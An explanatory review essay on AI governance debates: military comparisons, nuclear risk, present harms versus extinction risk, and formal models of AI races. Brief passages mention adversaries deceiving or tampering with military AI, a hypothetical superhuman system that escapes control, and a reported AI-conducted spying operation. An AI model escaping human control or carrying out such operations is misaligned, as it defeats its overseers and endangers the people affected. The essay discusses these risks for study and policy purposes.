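Allen and Chan chose four technologies that had already proved transformative, so the comparisons cannot show that AI will be too. A fair test would include technologies that disappointed their backers. For example, the United States spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber and canceled the project in 1961. Four cases are also too few to show which of five characteristics explains why a policy worked. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has largely held, so the failed ban on aircraft does not show that such bans always fail.

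The comparisons are more useful for showing why an old policy might not work for AI. The Stimson Center explains that nuclear weapons, stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons came from closed government programs. They were expensive, difficult to build and of little use outside defense, so governments could control access through secrecy and classification. AI comes largely from companies that sell to everyone. A policy that depended on secrecy in 1950 therefore needs a new justification if it is applied to AI, however powerful AI turns out to be.

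### Horowitz on who gains from an enabling technology

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the comparison with weapons was misleading. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he called AI an "enabling" technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile. A missile has one purpose, while the same image-recognition method can tag vacation photos, identify products for a store or find objects in Maven's video.

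If AI is like electricity, inventing it first matters less than using it well. Horowitz applied his "adoption capacity" theory to AI. Under this theory, a military innovation spreads according to how much money and reorganization it requires. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it used the planes mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realized that a carrier could be a mobile airfield.

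By this reasoning, Maven was easy to adopt because it threatened nobody's status. Swarms of cheap drones would be harder to adopt, because they could displace the fighter pilots who run the air force. They would also challenge a preference for a few excellent machines over many adequate ones, which dates from the Second World War. Horowitz saw a warning in the US Navy's decision to buy a refueling drone instead of developing a stealthy armed one. The decision is weak evidence of a general problem, since the navy may have needed refueling more.

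He did not know whether the most important military AI would come from commercial products, so he considered both possibilities.

| | Commercial AI supplies most military uses | The most important uses are purely military |
|---|---|---|
| How it spreads | Companies sell it, copy it or publish the code | Rivals must steal it or work out the design from what they can observe |
| Advantage of being first | Short-lived | Possibly long-lasting |
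| Who gains | Many countries with advanced economies, and the gap between them narrows | Mainly the United States, China and Russia |
| Historical comparison | Competition in steel and chemicals in the late 19th century | Stealth aircraft, though Horowitz thought AI would be easier to copy |
| Danger for a leading power | A rival with similar technology organizes its forces better, as Germany did against France in 1940 | A rival adopts a breakthrough that is hard to copy |

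Rich countries that are short of recruits, such as Australia, would have particular reason to replace soldiers with machines. Autocrats would too, because they distrust their own people. South Korea had already developed a semi-autonomous gun, the SGR-A1, to guard its border with North Korea.

The cost of computing could either limit advanced AI to a few countries or allow it to spread widely. Training an advanced system takes expensive hardware, which keeps most countries from doing it. But the finished system needs far less, so a country that could never have trained it might still run a copy. An MQ-9 Reaper drone flown by software would look the same from outside as one flown by a remote pilot. Countries would therefore struggle to measure each other's progress, and Horowitz expected them to assume the worst, however quickly the technology spread.

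His theory identifies which facts matter but does not predict who will win. He later repeated in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* that AI's general-purpose character would limit the advantage of being first in most areas. The gains may still be unequal, because if organization matters as much as he claimed, a country could fall behind rivals that use the same software.

Horowitz considered only narrow AI, which he thought most likely to affect militaries over the following two decades. He doubted that any country could gain a large enough lead in AGI to keep others from catching up. Seven years later, Perry World House, the Penn research center he directs, published a set of papers on that subject, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). The contributors disagreed about whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive power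 to more people. They agreed that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI, and one proposed alternative was an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

### The Center for a New American Security's survey of uses

Horowitz and Allen also contributed to a 2018 series on AI and international security from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In July, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018) borrowed the writer Kevin Kelly's formula for start-ups, "Take X and add AI," and surveyed uses of AI in cybersecurity, information security, economic and financial statecraft, defense, intelligence, homeland security, diplomacy and development.

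The range of fields supports the view that AI is an enabling technology. It also shows why officials had trouble deciding what to do, since a list of everything AI might improve does not indicate what to fund first. Two weeks later, CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) likened AI to electricity and the combustion engine, as Horowitz had, but he co-wrote the paper, so this was not independent support. A June primer in the same series (CNAS 2018) predicted a process of "cognitization" comparable to industrialization. Its evidence included an estimate that existing technology could automate about 45 percent of the tasks in American jobs, though the estimate did not measure whether employers would automate them.

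### Danzig on losing control

Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the Navy, challenged the assumption that a technological lead makes a country safer. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he argued that "superiority is not synonymous with security". His case went roughly as follows:

1. Experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks suggests that complex, opaque and novel technologies will produce accidents, unexpected behavior and sabotage.
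2. Superiority deters enemies from attacking, but it cannot deter accidents.
3. New military technology almost always spreads soon after its invention, often to countries that spend less on safety.
4. As more countries adopt it, their systems interact in more ways.
5. The pursuit of superiority should therefore be expected to increase the risk of losing control.

If three countries each have one autonomous system, three pairs of systems could interact. With ten countries there are 45 pairs, and no country can test its own system against all the others in advance.

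Danzig thought that keeping "humans in the loop", so that a person approves each important action, offered little protection and would offer less over time. He wanted the Pentagon to plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks, and to design systems that fail less harmfully and recover more easily. An opponent's accident with a pathogen or an AI system could also harm the United States, so he wanted the country to help its opponents control their technology through shared reporting systems, joint contingency plans, norms and treaties.

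He admitted that nobody could reliably estimate these risks. So although his argument makes a good case that a lead carries hidden risks, a defense secretary could not use it to decide how much of the lead to give up. It also depends on rivals sharing information about their weapons' failures, which each side could use against the other.

Paul Scharre of CNAS made a related point in Foreign Policy in September 2018. Battlefields lack the circuit breakers that stop flash crashes on stock exchanges, he argued, so two autonomous forces might escalate a clash into a "flash war" before their commanders understood what was happening. Danzig's concerns also reached the Oxford group, since Dafoe thanked both him and Matthijs Maas, a co-author of the Dutch study, for comments on the 2018 agenda.

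### Geist and Lohn on nuclear war

In 2018 RAND, a research organization with a long history of work for the American military, published Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* Geist and Lohn held a series of workshops with specialists in nuclear security, AI research, AI policy and government, and asked them to look ahead to 2040. The workshops were a good way to learn what informed people feared and why they disagreed. They could not give a probability of war, because the participants were not a representative sample and could not check their expectations against experience.

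Geist and Lohn described three camps. "Complacents" doubted that AI would become good enough at the hardest military tasks to change nuclear strategy. "Alarmists" thought AI was too dangerous to have any role in nuclear decisions. "Subversionists" worried mainly that an enemy could deceive or tamper with an AI system, for example by feeding it false data. Better technology would answer the complacents' doubts, but it might not reassure a subversionist, since a highly accurate system can still fail when somebody sets out to fool it.

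The RAND study worked through two examples. In one, AI finds and tracks an enemy's nuclear weapons, which could leave the enemy unable to strike back. Suppose a country has 40 mobile missile launchers, and an attacker can find each one independently and destroys every launcher it finds:

- If the attacker finds each launcher with 90 percent probability, four survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 40 is about 1.5 percent.
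- If the probability rises to 99 percent, the chance of destroying all 40 is about 67 percent.

A modest improvement in tracking could therefore make a hopeless attack tempting. Real launchers are not independent targets, since one flaw in the attacker's software could hide several at once. But even if the defender's leaders are not certain that the system works, believing they might lose everything may lead them to disperse their weapons or give field commanders more authority to fire. Either step makes an accident or a hasty launch more likely. In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, Lohn and Geist (2018) stressed that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never controlled a weapon.

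The other example is an AI adviser that leaders trust in a crisis. A good adviser might identify an apparent attack as a false alarm or a threat as a bluff. Some participants thought AI could eventually make fewer errors than people and make the world more stable. The danger is greatest before then, if military competition pushes governments to rely on a system that is not ready. Geist and Lohn thought AI could worsen nuclear instability by 2040 even with modest technical progress.

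### The National Security Commission on AI

In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had called for a national AI strategy like the Cold War strategy for space. Its vice chair, Robert Work, had promoted the Third Offset and launched Maven as deputy secretary of defense. Matheny, who had commissioned Allen and Chan's report, was also a member.

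In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. It called for the military to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and for federal spending on non-defense AI research to double each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Congress did not approve growth on that scale. Several commissioners had argued for years that AI deserved more money and attention, so the commission's conclusion was not an independent test of Allen and Chan's argument.

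The studies of 2017 and 2018 probably had more influence through the people involved than through particular recommendations. Matheny founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in January 2019. *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021) describes the center as also preparing future policymakers and analysts. Allen went to work at the Pentagon's new AI center. Horowitz worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024 and helped revise its policy on autonomous weapons.

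### Autonomous weapons and human control of nuclear use

That policy, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, and requires them to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A January 2023 revision kept this standard and clarified which weapons need approval from senior officials. The commission had also opposed a global ban, partly because it did not expect Russia or China to comply and nobody could verify compliance.

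Many other governments want binding limits on autonomous weapons. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026, and in December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks. The United States supported that resolution but opposed a similar one in 2025. The main expert group on the issue works under a UN convention on conventional weapons and decides by consensus, so a single major power can block any agreement. Its mandate runs until the convention's review conference in November 2026, which leaves almost no time to meet Guterres's deadline.

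Governments have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. The commission urged the United States to affirm that only people may authorize their use, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. Britain and France made similar commitments. China joined the United States in a statement on human control in November 2024, but Russia has not made a comparable promise.

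These promises address the fear that a machine might launch missiles on its own, but they do much less about the danger Geist and Lohn described. Humans still make the decision when a president orders a strike because software predicts an imminent enemy attack, or when a government disperses its missiles because it fears a rival's tracking system. The American wording goes further than most because it also covers the information a president receives, but it does not specify how an officer could check the software's conclusion in a few minutes. Horowitz returned to the problem in an article on AI and strategic stability, which he discussed in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026).

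## Dispute over present harms and extreme future risks

People in AI governance disagreed about whether to put first the harms AI was already causing or the largest harms it might cause later. Geist and Lohn studied how AI might help cause a nuclear war by 2040. At about the same time, researchers in New York were studying people who had already lost welfare benefits because of an algorithm.

### The AI Now Institute's reports

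In July 2016 Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google chaired a symposium in New York with the Obama White House. According to the AI Now Institute's web page *2016 Symposium*, 100 experts spent a day discussing inequality, labor, ethics and healthcare. Crawford and Whittaker later founded the AI Now Institute at New York University. Crawford gave their reason in the institute's announcement of its 2017 report: "People are already being affected by these systems."

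The 2016 report recommended giving marginalized people a part in overseeing AI and diversifying the research workforce. As Boing Boing (2016) reported, it also called for changing two American laws, on computer fraud and digital copyright, so they would not prevent independent audits of AI systems.

*AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) made ten recommendations. The boldest was that public agencies responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education should stop using "black box" systems. At a minimum, agencies should open these systems to public auditing, testing and review. The AI Now Institute cited two systems whose flaws were found only when someone examined them. Journalists at ProPublica had found that a program courts used to predict reoffending was biased against African Americans, and researchers in Pittsburgh had found that a program for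 sorting pneumonia patients missed a major risk factor.

Campolo and colleagues also wanted companies to test systems for bias before release, monitor them afterwards and keep records of their training data. On labor, they cited estimates that machines could do about a third of the tasks in most workers' jobs. But they thought researchers had neglected how employers were already using software to hire, track and manage people, who often did not know how it evaluated them. Dafoe's agenda, by contrast, focused on workers whom machines might replace.

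By December 2018 the institute had more cases. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) described how the American immigration agency ICE had altered its risk assessment program to recommend detention for every immigrant in custody. More accurate AI would not have prevented this, because officials had chosen the result. The report described a growing "accountability gap" between the people who build and profit from AI and those most likely to suffer from it. It called for strict limits on facial recognition, protection for whistleblowers, and more power for the agencies that already oversee fields such as health and education. Whittaker and colleagues doubted that a national AI safety body would know enough about each field, which put them at odds with Tutt.

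The institute's 2018 proposal for algorithmic impact assessments would have made reviews of public systems routine. For example, before buying software that flags welfare claims for possible fraud, a city would announce the plan, publish its own assessment of how the software might treat different groups, and invite comments. Outside researchers could study the system over time, and people it harmed could challenge its use. The proposal's weakness is that agencies assess products they already want to buy, so the process depends heavily on outsiders. Whittaker and colleagues therefore also wanted companies that sell to governments to give up trade secrecy claims that prevent a full audit.

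### The distraction argument

In his 2017 policy roadmap, Calo doubted that AI would threaten humanity's existence in the foreseeable future. He also warned that too much concern about an apocalypse could distract policymakers from immediate problems and discourage investment in research on them. Crawford had written in 2016 that such fears were "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" (quoted in Prunkl and Whittlestone, *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, 2020).

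Calo's two claims do not depend on each other. Someone could take the danger of extinction seriously and still think it gets too much attention, or dismiss the danger and think that talking about it does no harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the claim about distraction into two causal steps. Talk of existential risk must cause something, such as more hype and investment, and that must draw effort away from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation for recent events, that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment then caused the worry. This is plausible for the years after 2022 but cannot answer Calo and Crawford, who were writing well before ChatGPT existed.

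### The Oxford case for extreme risks

Dafoe argued that the world neglects extreme risks partly because so much of the harm would fall on other countries and later generations. Suppose a country with 5 percent of the world's people could spend $1 billion to prevent $10 billion of expected harm, spread evenly around the world. The benefit to humanity is ten times the cost, but the country's own share is only $500 million, so it has no selfish reason to pay. If half of the harm would fall on people not yet born, the country's present citizens gain only $250 million.

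He also thought that preparation had to start early, because people are bad at noticing when an important technology is close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that nobody would fly for fifty years, but they flew two years later. Scientists took about ten years after discovering penicillin to demonstrate its value convincingly. Both technologies succeeded, so these cases don't show how often a technology that seems distant really is distant.

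The argument about who bears the harm also applies to many of AI Now's cases. When a faulty benefits program fails, the people who depend on it go hungry, not the company that sold it. Those people can sue or vote, which future generations cannot, although Whittaker and colleagues pointed out that they are often the least able to contest a decision. This is a good reason to create institutions that consider the interests of future generations, but it does not show that extreme risks are likely enough to take priority. Dafoe was cautious on this point in his preface, but he wrote in his abstract that the consequences of AI could plausibly "dwarf other global concerns".

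### Attempts at reconciliation

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and argued that their dispute was a poor use of attention. He thought the more important division was between researchers who build AI out of intellectual interest and those who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists both belong to the second group, so both gain when more AI researchers care about social effects. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge also described two seemingly separate communities and argued that the links between their concerns deserved more study.

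Prunkl and Whittlestone questioned the division between near-term and long-term issues. Brundage, for example, had defined short-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Prunkl and Whittlestone replaced the two categories with four questions, each with a range of answers. The table applies these questions to three cases.

| Question | Software that scores defendants for bail | Face recognition that helps a government stay in power | A superhuman system that escapes control |
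|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability:** how advanced is the AI? | Current | Current | Far beyond current |
| **Impact:** how far ahead do the effects reach? | Mostly immediate | Possibly decades | Possibly permanent |
| **Certainty:** how well do people understand the problem? | Well | Partly | Poorly |
| **Extremity:** how large is the harm? | Serious for each defendant | Severe for a whole country | Worldwide |

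The middle column covers work that a division into two camps can miss. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers were neglecting the lasting effects of existing AI, which they said was the subject of most of their own work. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) went further, arguing that the social and political harms of current systems could worsen other existential risks. Matthijs Maas's 2023 literature review, *Advanced AI governance*, also covers research on today's systems where it offers lessons for later ones.

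In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni publicly argued that superhuman AI was not a threat to humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never required superintelligence to be near. Etzioni's point was about capability, while Bostrom's was about how extreme the effects would be once the capability arrived. Both could be right, so separating the four questions resolves this part of the disagreement.

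They still disagreed about whether anyone could usefully work on the problem so early. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared such work to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A foundation might have to choose between keeping 1,000 people from wrongly losing their benefits, which is nearly certain to work, and funding research that might make human extinction less likely. If the research lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten million, the expected gain among the roughly 8 billion people alive today is 800 lives, and many donors would choose it. If it lowers the chance by one in ten billion, the expected gain is less than one life. Nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth. Counting future generations makes the possible gain far larger without making the estimate more reliable.

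### Whether one concern crowds out the other

The best test of the distraction argument so far concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

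Reading about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Its effect on their views of immediate harms was much less clear:

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in an earlier experiment | Change in the June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant after correction |
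| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significant after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

The correction accounts for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction argument, and it did not recur in the larger experiment that followed. In every group, people also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely.

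These are good reasons to doubt that a few alarming headlines make people care less about bias or job losses. But *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went too far in concluding that the whole claim about distraction "simply is not true". A participant can rate two dangers highly, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget or a legislature with limited time has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which were closer to Calo's original worry. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

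Talking about present harms may be a better way to get the public to act on AI than talking about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argued that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public pressure. It reported, based partly on tests with 1,063 people, that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

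### How far apart the two research communities are

By the 2020s, researchers usually called the two sides AI ethics and AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords to classify 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped the co-authorships. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. A safety researcher could reach 16.9 percent of ethics researchers within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were assigned at random.

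Some of their other results make the division look less severe. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller stressed that 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two fields, and inferred that contact depends on a few people. But the share of paths was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the field labels, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors, not from the divide. The study did not count citations, so it could not show whether people who never work together read each other's papers.

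For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half on AI ethics and half on AI safety. They had a language model score how directly each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The model scored 95.4 percent of the papers low on both. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Only 32 papers, most of them on the ethics side, rejected the other field's approach, and 59 made a serious attempt to connect the two.

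A low score does not necessarily mean a researcher is avoiding the other field, since someone who tests whether an image classifier can handle blurred photographs may have no reason to mention it. The classifications are also rough. The model's scores matched the human checkers' only moderately at first, and more closely after the checkers read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted every paper from the AI, Ethics, and Society conference as ethics, even though Prunkl and Whittlestone presented their case for crossing the divide at that conference.

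Both studies show that the two communities work mostly apart. Neither study measured funding, so they do not show that either community takes resources from the other. Testing the distraction argument properly would require tracking grants and regulators' working hours over several years to see whether money and time for present harms fell as interest in extreme risks rose.

### The effect of faster progress

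By 2026, time had become a poor way to separate the two concerns. In 2017, an AI system that could do most of the work of a spying operation would have looked like a long-term issue under Brundage's definition. Anthropic reported such an operation in 2025. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of the experts, followed by centralized power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent), while 21.6 percent chose "dangerous capabilities". Random choices would have given each area 12.5 percent, so the experts showed some agreement but no consensus. Their leading worries came from both sides of the old division.

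Faster progress strengthens Dafoe's argument for preparing early, and AI researchers now expect advanced AI sooner than they did in 2016. But AI is also more widely used, so a biased or carelessly built system can hurt more people now. A government therefore cannot decide whether to start with present harms or future risks based on progress alone.

Disagreement about evidence has continued too. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* dismissed warnings about existential risk as unhelpful fearmongering. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply published in 2024, argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That principle is sound, but it provides neither a threshold for ignoring a risk nor a way to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened.

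According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers treat a harmful system mainly as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. ICE fully controlled its altered program, and that control made the program dangerous to the people in custody. People who believe that society should help its worst-off members first could accept the shortest forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and still address cases like this one first, unless they also thought a catastrophe was likely enough to be the greater threat to those same members.

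## Dispute over describing AI development as a race

By 2018, politicians, executives and analysts often described AI development as a race. Some researchers thought the description was accurate and wanted governments to plan for a race. Others feared that calling AI development a race would make companies and countries less careful, whether or not the description was accurate.

In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe considered a race plausible and asked what might start one. He mentioned "Sputnik moments", which alarm the public, and an "Einstein-Szilard letter", which alarms leaders. In the original letter, Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Germany never came close, but the United States built one anyway, which shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can have much the same effect as a real competitor.

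Dafoe also asked whether races are more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead. He called this plausible but cited an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which competition is fiercest when competitors are far apart. The main support for the idea that close races are more dangerous came from a short paper by three of his Oxford colleagues.

### The 2013 racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

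A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving its rival a reason to overtake it.

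1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ.
2. If the rival lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*.
3. If the rival cuts its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, it wins and can expect about *s* − Δ.
4. The rival therefore cuts its safety whenever *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

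Armstrong and colleagues give the leader's best safety level as Δ/*e*, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. At that level, the rival expects a payoff of 0.1 whether it holds back or overtakes. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the rival would overtake, because it would expect almost 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.25 from holding back.

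The chance of disaster depends on the ratio of the lead to the enmity:

| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

The paper's most surprising result concerns information. The authors compared teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are drawn at random from a given range:

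| What each team knows | Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. A team without this information must choose one level of safety for every situation. But the other two rows change order between the columns, so the model does not support a general rule that teams should hide their progress. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy could make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

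More competitors usually raise the chance of disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, that chance is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. "Racing to the Precipice" therefore favored encouraging teams to merge and trying to reduce enmity through shared discoveries and common aims.

The model shows how competition could lead careful people to take enormous risks, but it cannot show how large the risks are. Nobody has measured Δ or *e* for real companies, and the 80 percent figure follows entirely from the numbers chosen. In the model, teams compete for one prize and each chooses once, so nobody can slow down after seeing a rival do so, and no government can set a minimum level of safety. The model also assumes that cutting safety always makes a team faster, which would be wrong if an unsafe system often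 failed to do its job.

### Later models and an experiment

Allowing firms to respond to each other changes the results. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can race, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

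Suppose two firms' profits grow by 20 percent a year if both race, and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed. If both firms instead keep pace with safety knowledge, their profits grow by 10 percent a year and they face no risk. In the simplest version, where racing carries a constant risk, both do better by pacing themselves if that risk is above 10 percent a year. Each might still be tempted to pull ahead, so they may not pace themselves even though both would benefit.

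Fudenberg and Koh found that firms race when the danger is low and pace themselves when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. They also found that pacing is harder to maintain if firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

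This result suggests the opposite of the 2013 finding on information. In the earlier model, a team can use knowledge about its rival only to decide how much safety to give up. When firms interact repeatedly and keep adjusting their plans, as real companies do, they can use the same knowledge to detect cheating and respond to it. Transparency is therefore more likely to help if firms already have some arrangement to protect.

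*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries and finds that self-interest can lead them to a moratorium. To see when, suppose the countries are equally capable. A country that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 73 percent, but its AI has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster. Winning is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0.

- If the loser still gets 0.8, each country expects 0.9 when both hold back, and one that races alone expects about 0.84. Neither has a reason to race.
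- If the loser gets only 0.2, each expects 0.6 when both hold back, and one that races alone expects about 0.67. Both have a reason to race.

A promise to share the benefits of AI, as Bostrom and colleagues proposed, could reduce the pressure to race by making defeat less damaging, but only if the competing countries believed it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence about how people behave. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the game with language models as players, sets out the rules. In each round a player earns 1 if both choose safe development and 2 if both choose unsafe. If they choose differently, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasts nine rounds on average, and a player's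 risk of failure grows with each unsafe choice.

Participants tended to choose unsafe development when they fell behind, which supports the idea that a small gap can be dangerous because the developer behind may try to close it. But the data did not support the researchers' prediction about how the level of risk would affect choices, so models in which players weigh the danger precisely may predict people's behavior poorly. The participants were also playing for themselves, while a company's decision passes through managers, lawyers and investors.

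*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to quantify an AI race. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power they devote to capability research would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent.

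Gan made clear that those figures describe a scenario. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of competition at whatever level would make labs go that fast. His conclusion that competition for the commercial prize explains most of the speed is thus partly a result of how he built the model. He calculated how much competition the assumed speed would require and did not measure actual competition. In his calculations, no level of competition could explain that speed if the period lasted less than about 13 months.

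### Risks of the word and risks of the race

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the danger of an actual race from the danger of describing AI development as one, though people often discuss the two together. An actual race could encourage developers to neglect safety and governance or make conflict more likely. Politicians and companies can spread the story of a race even if nobody is yet cutting corners. The paper shared the best paper award at the first AI, Ethics, and Society conference.

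Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that companies were competing for a limited number of talented researchers and that China had announced its ambition to lead. They worried that race language might make such competition worse. They wanted researchers to help reduce the danger, partly by describing AI development in ways that encourage cooperation.

The case against calling AI development a race is strongest if competitors' expectations are self-fulfilling. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, at intermediate levels of danger, a firm paces itself if it expects its rival to do the same, and races if it expects a race. Persuading both firms that a race is inevitable could then help cause one. The language would make no difference at low levels of danger, where both firms race, or at high levels, where both slow down. Its effect therefore depends on how dangerous the competitors think racing is,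 which the 2018 paper could not establish.

Some security analysts agreed about the danger but did not want to ignore the competition. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that a country should worry less about falling behind than about how everyone would act if they believed they were in a race. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI arms races involving different countries and armed groups, because AI is software with many uses. Defense One (2018) also warned against focusing on weapons, since the benefits of AI could be unequal enough to destabilize countries economically. These writers mostly disputed what kind of competition it was, and renaming it would not remove the reasons for competing.

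### Whether a responsible leader lowers the risk

The main reply is that somebody will build advanced AI, so it is better if a careful developer builds it with time to spare. This was one reason for wanting the United States to keep its lead. In Dafoe's version of the argument, if a race is likely, and a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, then leaders should arguably try to stop their capabilities from spreading.

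In the 2013 model, a policy of staying ahead can reduce the chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers that chance from 80 to 60 percent. But if the methods used to gain that lead also double the rival's enmity to 1, the chance returns to 80 percent. To reduce the risk, the policy has to widen the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

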